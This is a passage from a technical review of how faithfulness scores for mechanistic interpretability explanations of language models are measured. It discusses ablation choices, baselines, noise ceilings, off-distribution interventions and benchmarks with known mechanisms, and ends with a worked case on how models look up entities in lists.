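They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

The original study of the names circuit in GPT-2 small reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full network's logit difference. It replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, at the token positions that the explanation specified. Miller and colleagues instead replaced the signals along every connection outside the circuit. This test matches the published explanation more closely, because the explanation also specifies which heads pass information to which others, but the median recovery rose well above 100%. Replacing activations at every position lowered the scores, as did using values from individual texts instead of averages, though the latter difference was not statistically significant for connections. Some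 combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

The score also depended on details unrelated to the network's mechanism. It rose with the number of texts used to calculate the averages, and it changed depending on whether averaging came before or after division. If the full network's logit differences on two texts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each text and then averaging gives (75% + 1,000%)/2, or 538%. The original study averaged first. On some single texts, the names circuit scored tens of thousands of percent.

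The choice of replacement values also mattered for another circuit, which helps Pythia-2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with values from a text about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit got no answers right, far worse than when they used averages. An average removes information about the athlete, while a value from another text also pushes the network towards a specific wrong answer. They note that this doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the network recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit.

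Even when researchers know the program a network runs, the correct circuit depends on the ablation they choose. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that reports what share of the tokens so far are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position. That connection belongs in the circuit if researchers test it by setting it to zero, which breaks the network, but not if they replace its signal with one from another text, which changes nothing because the positions are the same in every text. Three circuit-finding algorithms had appeared to do badly on this network in earlier work, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues matched the method and target of ablation to those used to define the correct circuit.

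They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zero tests whether a circuit includes the decision to output a name. Averages over similar sentences preserve the information that a name comes next, so replacing activations with them tests how the circuit chooses the name. A causal model of binding raises the same issue. If all the counterfactual inputs are questions about who loves what, every swapped vector still carries the instruction to answer with a name, and a high score gives no evidence about how the network computes that instruction.

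The choice of texts can also affect which explanation a researcher finds. In their study of GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. The searches often gave substantially different circuits. One cause is that a component's measured effect varies widely between inputs from the same distribution, so the average that determines whether it is included in the circuit is uncertain. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how stable a circuit is under resampling. The same check would be useful for an alignment, since an interval around its score is calculated as if the alignment were fixed.

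### Inputs unlike those in the test set

An interval describes the population the researcher sampled, but people often want an explanation so they can predict what a network will do in new situations. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simplified versions of a network remain faithful on unfamiliar inputs.

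Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Its second attention layer does this by comparing vectors of 32 numbers. The researchers simplified these vectors by keeping only the directions in which the vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings.

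With just four directions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unseen patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network often disagreed with it, so someone relying on the simplified network would have wrongly expected the original to fail.

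A different simplification, which forced the second layer to attend only to the position with the highest attention score, made the opposite error. It matched the original network on familiar and unfamiliar patterns. On strings nested more deeply than in training, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified network did slightly better, so it was a flawed explanation because it didn't reproduce all of the original's errors.

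Friedman and colleagues suggest that the first method kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones that distinguish similar depths. The coarse features vary most and are usually enough for familiar strings.

They found similar gaps in four-layer transformers that predict the next character of computer code. After training on Java, simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gap came from simplifying a head that appears to help copy words from earlier in the code. When they reduced its vectors from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified network matched 75% of the original's correct predictions of characters in repeated words in Java, and as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Java code with deeper nesting did not cause a gap, perhaps because other clues in human-written code help to predict the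 brackets.

The networks were small, and the comparisons used ordinary runs without interchange interventions, so we can't infer from the results how much a typical causal model's IIA would fall. But the same problem could easily affect an alignment, because researchers also choose its directions using a sample of inputs. Friedman and colleagues advise testing explanations on inputs that differ systematically from the original sample. Adding such inputs when building the simplification may help, but they warn that the simplification could still miss important features that vary little. For binding, a researcher could find an alignment on lists of ten sentences and then test it, unchanged, on longer lists and differently worded questions.

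### Activations the network never produces

Swapping activations between two ordinary texts can still put the network into a state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates avoids this problem for every swap.

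They then examined three common techniques in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and using a trained alignment to swap selected directions. All three produced activations measurably further from the natural ones than a natural comparison group was.

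This can be harmless. If the later layers ignore the direction in which an activation is unusual, the computation is the same as before. But an unusual activation can also produce the predicted answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. In one of their examples, a layer receives four numbers and computes

$$y=h_1-h_2+\tfrac12h_3+\tfrac12h_4,$$

and the answer depends on whether $y$ is positive. On every natural input $h_1$ equals $h_2$, so these two cancel and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ matter. Let the original input produce (1, 1, 1, 1), so that $y=1$, and let the counterfactual input produce (3, 3, −1, −1), so that $y=-1$. Swapping only $h_2$ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y=-1$. The network now gives the counterfactual input's answer, which seems to show that it uses $h_2$ to decide. In fact $h_2$ never affects the decision on a natural input.

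Grant and colleagues acknowledge that such exact cancellation is unlikely in a real network. In a second example, the extra route is a unit that outputs $h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4$ if this is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for every natural input from class A or class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit then outputs 0.5, and this alone makes the network answer "A". Grant and colleagues also show that an unusual activation may have no visible effect in one context and change the answer in another, so a test on a few contexts can miss the problem.

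Some of the most useful tests require unnatural states. For example, to distinguish the position model from the word model, we give the network a vector that stores clause 1 when the queried food is in clause 2, a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. Grant and colleagues make the related point that whether a departure from natural states is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

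Grant and colleagues' remedy is to train alignments to produce more natural activations. If a swap should leave one variable with the value $u$ and another with the value $w$, they average natural activations that have these values and penalise the alignment for the distance between the swapped activation and this average. On a small artificial task, training on this penalty instead of on the network's answers reduced the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 0.99 in both cases. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small penalty to the usual training reduced the distance without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing departures from natural activations doesn't rule out an active hidden route, and they offer no general method for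 identifying harmful departures.

Some researchers now check how unusual their modified activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that activations in Google's Gemma 3 kept nearly the same direction after interventions, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. This is weak reassurance, because natural activations at the same position already had similarities of about 0.997 or more to one another. The study's comparison of two neighbouring positions is more useful. Their activations were equally typical before a swap, but the swap restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence at one position and none at the other, which is hard to explain as general disruption. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags activations that are far from the natural average, and labels them harmful if they also have a large effect on the output. That rule could easily lead researchers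 to discard good evidence, since swapping a variable that the network uses should have a large effect.

A more direct test suggests that distance is a poor guide to whether an intervention's success is genuine. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on ordinary test sentences, but could become active when an intervention pushed later layers outside their normal range. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify false successes, meaning successful interventions that had depended on them. On sentences such as "The king from Paris said that", where the model must choose "he" or "she", they tested whether the distance to the nearest natural activation could pick out the false successes. When one false and one genuine success were chosen at random,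 the false one was farther from its nearest natural activation only 21% to 46% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of pathway, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Their alternative reruns the network after the intervention while keeping each later neuron within the range it has on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. Its rankings were right 82% to 100% of the time when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

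When Liu and Chen applied the range test to unmodified versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one group of interventions on subject-verb agreement. For that group, they had barred the alignment from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, so this figure is weak evidence about ordinary swaps. But it shows that a trained alignment may be able to produce the predicted answer in an unmodified language model by pushing later neurons outside their normal range.

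## Baselines, upper bounds and networks with a known mechanism

To interpret a faithfulness score, we need to know what a worthless causal model and the best possible one would score on the same data. A mean JSS of 0.90 is impressive if a uniform guess scores 0.15 on the same swaps, but means very little if the guess scores 0.88.

### What a worthless causal model would score

The simplest baseline gives every candidate answer the same probability. Suppose there are 20 candidates and the network is certain of one of them. The average of the two distributions gives that candidate (1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525 and each of the others 0.025. The KL divergence from this average is log₂(1/0.525) = 0.930 bits for the network, and for the guess it is

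$$0.05\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.525}+0.95\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.025}=0.780\text{ bits}.$$

The JSD is the mean of the two, 0.855, so the uniform guess has a JSS of 0.145. It does much better when the network is less certain. If the network divides its probability equally among some of the 20 candidates, the scores are:

| Candidates sharing the network's probability | JSS of a uniform guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 |
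| 2 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.00 |

The researcher therefore has to calculate this baseline from the network's outputs after the swaps. The baseline may differ between layers, because a swap that disrupts the network's computation flattens its output distribution and brings it closer to any causal model that spreads its predictions. The random baseline for IIA stays fixed, since a random choice among 20 candidates is right 5% of the time however flat the network's distribution is.

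A second baseline uses the network's distribution without the intervention as its prediction, as if the swap had no effect. It is hard to beat when most swaps have little effect. With two clauses and random counterfactual inputs, for example, it has an IIA of about 0.5 even when the position model is exactly right.

Removing part of the causal model gives a third baseline, which tests whether that part is needed. Suppose a causal model uses both the clause number and the queried food, and its score falls from 0.92 to 0.91 without the food. There is then little reason to include the food. If the causal model has adjustable parameters, the researcher should refit them after the removal, or the reduced version will look worse than it is.

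### Oracles and noise ceilings

An oracle is a version of the causal model that receives the network's own value for one component instead of computing it. Suppose a causal model predicts which clause the network will look up and how much probability will go to the names in neighbouring clauses. It scores 0.85 out of 1, which rises to 0.95 when the researcher supplies the clause the network looked up. Errors in predicting the clause therefore account for 0.10 of the lost score, and the remaining 0.05 comes from elsewhere. The oracle's score is not a strict upper limit, because two errors in the original causal model might cancel out. The score also means little if the researcher supplies too much, since an oracle that receives the network's final answer will score well even if the rest of the causal model is wrong.

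A noise ceiling estimates how well any causal model could do, given variation that the model doesn't try to explain. For example, a causal model of binding makes the same prediction whatever the names are, but the network's distribution may vary with the names. The network itself adds no noise, since running it twice on the same text with the same swap gives the same distribution.

The researcher can estimate the ceiling by grouping the runs that the causal model treats as equivalent, splitting each group into two random halves, and using the average distribution in one half to predict every run in the other. Labelling each answer by its clause makes runs with different names comparable. Suppose the network assigns all its probability to the first clause's name on half the runs in a group and to the second clause's name on the rest. The prediction will be about (0.5, 0.5), which gives a JSS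 of 0.69. A causal model that scores 0.68 on this group is almost as good as its variables allow, so only a new variable could improve it much.

If the researcher averages distributions within groups before comparing them, comparing the averages of the two halves gives a ceiling that is too low. Suppose the average over all runs has a random error with variance $v$. Each half has half as many runs, so its average has variance $2v$, and the difference between the halves has variance $4v$. A perfect causal model has no sampling error, so the difference between it and the full average has variance $v$. For small differences the JSD is proportional to the squared difference, so the perfect model's JSD would be about a quarter of the JSD between the halves. If the two halves have a JSS of 0.96, a perfect causal model would therefore score about 0.99.

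### Placing a score between the two

With a floor and a ceiling, we can express a score $S$ as a fraction of the possible improvement:

$$\frac{S-S_{\text{floor}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}}-S_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The strongest available baseline is the fairest one to use. Suppose a simplified mechanism scores 0.90, a uniform guess scores 0.45 and the ceiling is 0.97. The mechanism covers 0.45/0.52, or 87%, of the distance from the uniform guess to the ceiling. If predicting no change scores 0.80, using that as the baseline lowers the figure to 0.10/0.17, or 59%.

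The ratio is unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close. With a floor of 0.90 and a ceiling of 0.92, a score of 0.915 is 75% of the way from floor to ceiling. If the score is uncertain by ±0.005, the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Reporting the floor, score and ceiling alongside the ratio lets readers see this problem. A better solution is to choose swaps for which the floor is low, such as those that should change the answer.

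### Untrained networks and control tasks

An untrained network has random weights, so it can't have learned a mechanism. If a method finds one anyway, the result is an artifact of the method.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, applied this check to the claim that language models learn from examples in a prompt by doing something equivalent to training on them with gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights. The evidence was the cosine similarity between two changes in each attention layer's outputs, one from putting the examples in the prompt and the other from training on them. Random changes scored close to zero, so a modest similarity looked meaningful.

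Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on a network with 1.3 billion parameters and on an untrained version that cannot learn from examples in its prompt. Averaged over five text classification datasets, both had a similarity of about 0.09. On a second score, which compares changes in where the network attends, the trained network averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. The trained network scored higher on three of the datasets and slightly lower on the other two. These results show that random noise had been too easy a baseline for both scores, although the scores compare internal changes rather than next-token distributions.

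They also found that the original attention-output score had a high floor built into it, because it rescaled every vector to length 1 before measuring the changes. Let $z$ be the vector without any examples, and add two unrelated random vectors, $r$ and $r'$, each with a squared length of $3\|z\|^2$. Both sums are twice as long as $z$, so after rescaling, the two changes point in the directions $r-z$ and $r'-z$. Their cosine similarity is

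$$\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\|r-z\|\,\|r'-z\|}\approx\frac{\|z\|^2}{2\|z\|\cdot2\|z\|}=\frac14.$$

The random vectors have nothing in common, but both changes contain $-z$.

A control task tests whether a method finds a mechanism that the trained network shouldn't have. In *CausalGym*, Arora and colleagues compared seven methods for choosing a direction in a language model's activations so that swapping the values along it changes a grammatical choice, such as "he" or "she". Only distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the network's output, training the direction to make the network give the counterfactual input's answer. For the control, Arora and colleagues replaced each pair of answers with "dog" and "give". A language model shouldn't choose between these words according to someone's gender, so success on the control shows how much a method can impose on the network.

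They measured effects as changes in log odds and subtracted the control effect to get a method's "selectivity". The averages over 29 tasks for Pythia-6.9B, the largest model in their comparison, were:

| Method | Effect on real answers | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Direction used by a linear classifier | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two groups' averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |

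DAS had by far the largest effect, but subtracting the control effect to measure selectivity removed three quarters of it. Selectivity can exceed the original effect because a control effect can be negative. The linear classifier was more selective than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters. DAS also had an effect in an untrained Pythia model.

A large control effect indicates that DAS can force an output, so success on the real task is weaker evidence than it seems. The control doesn't test whether the network represents gender. Both versions of the task divide the inputs into the same two groups, so DAS may start from a genuine representation of gender and find a way to make it affect "dog" and "give".

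### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned comparisons with baselines into formal tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do better than the full network on about half of the inputs (between 40% and 60% in their experiments).
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full network's performance.
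- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing most connections from irrelevant paths, which the researchers add at random for comparison.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The compiled circuits passed all three tests, which were equivalence, independence and minimality. A circuit that continues repeated sequences, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", passed independence and minimality. The circuit that predicts parameter names in Python docstrings passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, one that predicts which name completes a sentence and one that predicts a later year, passed none.

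Some of these results are less decisive than they look. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit and the full model each do better than the other but ignores by how much, so a circuit with large errors in both directions could pass. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data don't show a violation, so passing is easier with little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these two tests would miss a faulty circuit.

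Two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. A circuit passes the first if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The names and years circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the network's connections. The circuits were clearly not arbitrary, but Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the years circuit and a fifth of those in the names circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

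The second flexible test is whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. When the replacement values came from another text, removing only the names circuit or only the years circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the network. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) later proposed extending this kind of testing to interpretability in general. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. In a similar demonstration, the paper trains a classifier on the activations of a BERT model with random weights,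 using 300 sentences from film reviews. The classifier predicts better than chance whether a review is positive, although the BERT model has learned nothing about reviews.

A correction for multiple tests removes only those of these false findings that are easiest to rule out. Other effects are large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network, so the paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on randomised versions. The researcher can randomise all the weights or one block, rotate the activations at the layer under study, or shuffle the labels. If the real network scores higher than all $B$ randomised versions, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 versions. According to the paper, researchers usually report IIA as a single number, without a measure of uncertainty or a comparison with randomised versions.

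For some faithfulness scores, an untrained language model is a baseline that is too easy to beat. It gives nearly equal probabilities to all candidates, so a causal model that makes one-hot predictions over 20 answers will have a JSS of only about 0.15 with it. A causal model that spreads its predictions evenly will score close to 1, simply because both distributions are flat. An untrained model is a much harder baseline to beat when the researcher trains an alignment, because a flexible enough alignment can reach a perfect IIA on a random network, as a later section explains.

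### Systems with a known explanation

To test whether a measure can distinguish a correct explanation from a subtly wrong one, researchers need systems whose mechanism they already know. Beating a baseline isn't enough, because a subtly wrong explanation can beat it too.

Méloux and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark from ten such systems: a gas, a population of predators and prey, heat spreading in one dimension and in two, a magnet, a transformer compiled from a sorting program, a gene network, two electronic circuits, and the MOS 6502 microprocessor. For each, they wrote down an accepted explanation, such as the ideal gas law, and matched its variables to the detailed simulation by hand. They then introduced faults, such as reversing a comparison in the explanation of the sorting program, replacing "exclusive or" with "or" in a logic circuit, and fixing one bit of the processor's main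 register at 0.

They compared over thirty measures of four kinds:

- Observational measures, such as mean squared error and the JSD, compare outputs on ordinary inputs.
- Functional measures compare how strongly the output responds to each input.
- Information-theoretic measures test what the internal states encode.
- Causal measures compare the effects of interventions.

The benchmark's target for each measure, after rescaling, was an error of at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a faulty one. The causal abstraction measures separated correct from faulty explanations most reliably. Several others failed on correct explanations, including some based on how much each input contributes to the variation in the output. The poor results for the JSD don't apply to mean JSS after interchange interventions, because the benchmark calculates the JSD by intervening only on the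 inputs.

The researchers used gas laws to test whether their measure, the causal abstraction error, rises as an explanation gets worse. At low density, the ideal gas law predicted pressure with an error of 0.02. The error rose steadily with density and approached 1 above a density of 0.45, where interactions between particles invalidate the law. The van der Waals equation, which allows for some of these interactions, remained accurate up to higher densities. The researchers also tested laws that made pressure proportional to different powers of temperature. The error was close to zero for the correct power of 1, and rose to about 0.7 for a power of 0.5 and 0.42 for 1.5.

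The six small experiments mentioned earlier had the following faults:

| Fault in the explanation | IIA | Causal abstraction error without outside disturbances | Full causal abstraction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a resource that affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Omits a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Gets an intermediate value wrong and corrects for it later | Missed | Caught | Caught |
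| Claims that an intermediate variable affects the output when it doesn't | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Is wrong about a value that never occurs in an ordinary run | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Claims that an intermediate variable doesn't affect the output when it does | Missed | Caught | Caught |

None of the observational, functional or information-theoretic measures caught the faults consistently.

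The first two rows show a weakness of IIA, which never intervenes on the parts of a system that the explanation leaves out. In the second experiment, the output normally copies the intermediate variable $m$, but it also becomes "true" whenever two omitted variables differ. These two variables never differ on an ordinary run, so finding this backup path requires intervening on them.

The third fault is less serious for a language model. The real system computes $m=2x$ and then $m+3$, while the faulty explanation computes $m=3x$ and then $\tfrac23m+3$. These are the same mechanism with $m in different units, and the explanation counts as wrong only because the benchmark fixes the units in advance. An activation in a language model has no natural units, so this explanation arguably should pass a test based on IIA.

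The last two results are puzzling. Swapping $m$ in the sixth experiment should change the system's output but not the explanation's, and IIA measures that kind of mismatch. In the fifth, the disputed value never occurs in an ordinary run, so a swap between ordinary runs shouldn't introduce it, unless random noise does. The paper explains neither result, so the reasons behind the first two failures are stronger evidence against IIA than the count of two successes out of six.

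The wider benchmark also provides little evidence about the benefit of disturbing omitted parts, because at most two of the ten systems have omitted parts. The evidence for this benefit comes mainly from the first two small experiments.

### Transformers with a planted mechanism

Compiled transformers, like the one in that benchmark, are quite unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they store each feature separately, whereas trained networks are thought to store many features in overlapping directions. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 transformers to follow mechanisms chosen in advance. Of these, 85 implement small programs, and one uses a simplified version of the names circuit.

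The method starts from interchange intervention training, which trains a network on swaps as well as ordinary inputs and penalises it when its output after a swap differs from the chosen causal model's prediction. Gupta and colleagues found that a network could match the causal model on every swap while components outside the alignment still affected its answers. They added a second penalty for cases where swapping one of those outside components changes the output. They trained the network until it matched the causal model on every swap in a validation set and swapping outside components never changed an answer.

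The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks. Gupta and colleagues also removed components from ordinary, compiled and planted networks for 11 tasks, and found that accuracy in the planted networks followed accuracy in the ordinary ones more closely than accuracy in the compiled networks did. Because they knew the correct circuits, they could rank methods for finding them. An automated method called ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier work on circuits identified by people had left this comparison unclear.

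*InterpBench* is useful for testing whether a method can find a mechanism, but much less useful for testing whether IIA is a valid measure, because the researchers used a perfect IIA, along with the check on outside components, to decide that each network had the intended mechanism. If IIA fails to detect some way a network can differ from that mechanism, both the training and the test will miss it.

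### How far the results carry over

A measure's failures on systems with a known mechanism are a better guide to how it will perform on language models than its successes are. If a measure scores an explanation as faithful even though the explanation omits a backup path in a system of a few variables, it can't be trusted to detect such an omission in a language model, where backup paths are probably more common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that when researchers disable one part of a language model, other parts sometimes compensate. A measure that detects every error in explanations of a small system may still miss errors that depend on many components at once.

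Choosing between explanations is also easier in these benchmarks, because one explanation is correct, the other contains a deliberate fault, and the researchers supply the alignment. For a language model, every available causal model is probably wrong somewhere, and the researcher has to search for an alignment. Cut-offs such as 0.10 and 0.15 therefore don't apply to language models, and neither does the finding that about 30 interventions were enough to detect most faults.

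A closer approximation is to plant a known feature in a real language model, as Liu and Chen did with their hidden pathways. To test causal models in a similar way, researchers could plant a second route to the answer in a language model and check whether the faithfulness score falls for an explanation that omits this route.

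## A worked case: how language models look up an entity in a list

The position model and the word model simplify two real hypotheses about how language models answer questions like "Who loves pie?". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh et al., ICLR 2026) tested both hypotheses alongside a third. A causal model that combines all three reached a mean JSS of 0.95.

### Longer lists

Earlier studies had concluded that language models answer such questions by position, as the position model does. In their conference slides, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger point out that the leading evidence came from only two models and one task, with two clauses per text and questions that always asked for the last item in a clause. Studies of lists with seven clauses had also found a positional mechanism, but it predicted the network's behaviour poorly.

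Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups of items that belong together. In their "music" task, each group has a person, a genre and an instrument, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", and the question names two of these and asks for the third. Nine of their ten tasks have three items per group, and the tenth, "boxes", has two, an object and a box. The networks' accuracy stayed above 98% as the lists grew, but the positional mechanism explained less and less of what happened after a swap.

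### Three mechanisms and a pair of texts that separates them

The positional mechanism is the same as the position model, and the lexical mechanism is the same as the word model. In the new candidate, the reflexive mechanism, the network stores a pointer to the answer itself, then follows it to where the answer appears in the text and copies the answer.

A pointer to the answer would explain how the network answers questions like "Who loves tea?", even though it sounds redundant to point to an answer the network must already have found. The lexical mechanism can't answer these questions because the name comes before the food. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, the network can copy this pointer, pass it to the last token and use it there to retrieve "Tim".

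To separate the three mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed pairs of texts like these:

- Original input: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Counterfactual input: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

After the usual swap of the last token's vector, each mechanism leads to a different answer.

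| Mechanism | What the saved vector carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Clause 2 | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the swap has no effect) | Nothing relevant | tea |

"Pie" is also the correct answer to the counterfactual question, so the model would also output it if the vector already contained the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore made the swap at the last layer before the network retrieves the answer, layer 18 in Gemma-2-2B. They also ran experiments, described below, to rule out this explanation.

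### What the network did

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determines the answer when the saved vector points to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounts for only about 20% of answers. Many of the remaining answers match the lexical or the reflexive mechanism, and the others match none of the three. These unexplained answers cluster around the group that the positional mechanism predicts, as if the positional signal were imprecise.

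Of the other two mechanisms, the reflexive one is stronger when the answer comes first in its group, and the lexical one is stronger when the answer comes last. They are about equally strong when the answer is in the middle. We would expect this pattern from the direction of attention, and it is good evidence for the account because the researchers did not have to adjust anything to get it.

The weakness in the middle appears gradually as lists grow from 3 groups to 20. Longer lists are also longer texts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the short lists with filler sentences until every text was as long as a 20-group list. The pattern still depended on the number of groups. Classifiers trained on the network's activations easily identified the first and last groups by position but confused those in the middle, which may explain the weakness.

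### The equation

The combined causal model gives each group $i$ in the original input a logit:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbb 1[i=i_L]+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbb 1[i=i_R].$$

The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms predict, which are 2, 1 and 3 in the example above. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the logit of a single group. The positional term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, so it also raises the logits of neighbouring groups. Its width depends on the position in a list of $n$ groups:

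$$\sigma(i_P)=\alpha\Big(\frac{i_P}{n}\Big)^2+\beta\,\frac{i_P}{n}+\gamma.$$

A softmax over the groups turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose $w_{\text{pos}}$ is 5, $\sigma$ is 1, the lexical weight is 1 and the reflexive weight is 2. The logits for "ale", "jam", "pie" and "tea" are then 2.21, 1.99, 3.21 and 0.27, which give probabilities of 0.21, 0.17, 0.58 and 0.03. The positional term is largest for "jam", but "ale" has a higher logit because it gets the lexical weight as well as a positional contribution from being next to "jam".

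A bell curve with a fixed area gets lower as it gets wider. One positional weight can therefore produce the pattern in the fitted curves, which have tall, narrow peaks at the ends of the list and low, broad ones in the middle.

For 20 groups, the equation has 44 fitted numbers: one positional weight, 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights and the three coefficients of $\sigma$. The researchers fit a new set for each network, task and type of question.

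The equation can't reproduce two effects that the same study found, because none of its terms depends on two indices at once. When the lexical and positional indices are close, the lexical peak in the network's logits grows and the positional one shrinks. When the lexical and reflexive indices are close, the lexical peak shrinks. If "close" means at most two groups apart, nearly a quarter of all pairs of indices are close.

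### From 1.2 million swaps to 8,000 distributions

Each of the three indices can take 20 values, which makes 8,000 combinations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for each combination, or 1.2 million in total. For each swap, they took the logits of the 20 possible answers and applied a softmax to those alone. They then averaged the 150 distributions for each combination.

The researchers used 70% of these 8,000 averages (5,600) to fit the 44 numbers, 15% to decide when to stop fitting, and the last 15% to calculate the score. They fitted the numbers by minimising the JSD, the same measure they used to calculate the score. With 5,600 distributions for 44 numbers, overfitting to individual combinations is not a serious concern.

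The table gives the mean JSS for Gemma-2-2B on the music task. The columns separate the scores by whether the question asked for the person, the genre or the instrument, which come first, second and third in each group.

| Causal model | Person | Genre | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with the network's own positional curve (oracle) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
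| All three, with a one-hot positional term | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian positional term alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Reflexive term alone | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Lexical term alone | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| One-hot prediction at the positional index | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
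| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The ablations show the same pattern as the swaps. Removing the lexical term barely lowers the score when the question asks for the person, but lowers it a lot when the question asks for the instrument. Removing the reflexive term has the opposite effect. The oracle replaces the Gaussian with the network's measured response to each positional index. In Gemma, it scores only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the full causal model, so the Gaussian describes the positional signal well. The Gaussian fits less well in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, where the oracle scores 0.97 or 0.98 and the full causal model scores 0.92 to 0.95.

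The uniform guess does well, with scores around 0.5, because the network's average distributions are fairly flat. It would also score around 0.5 if the network divided its probability equally among five or six answers.

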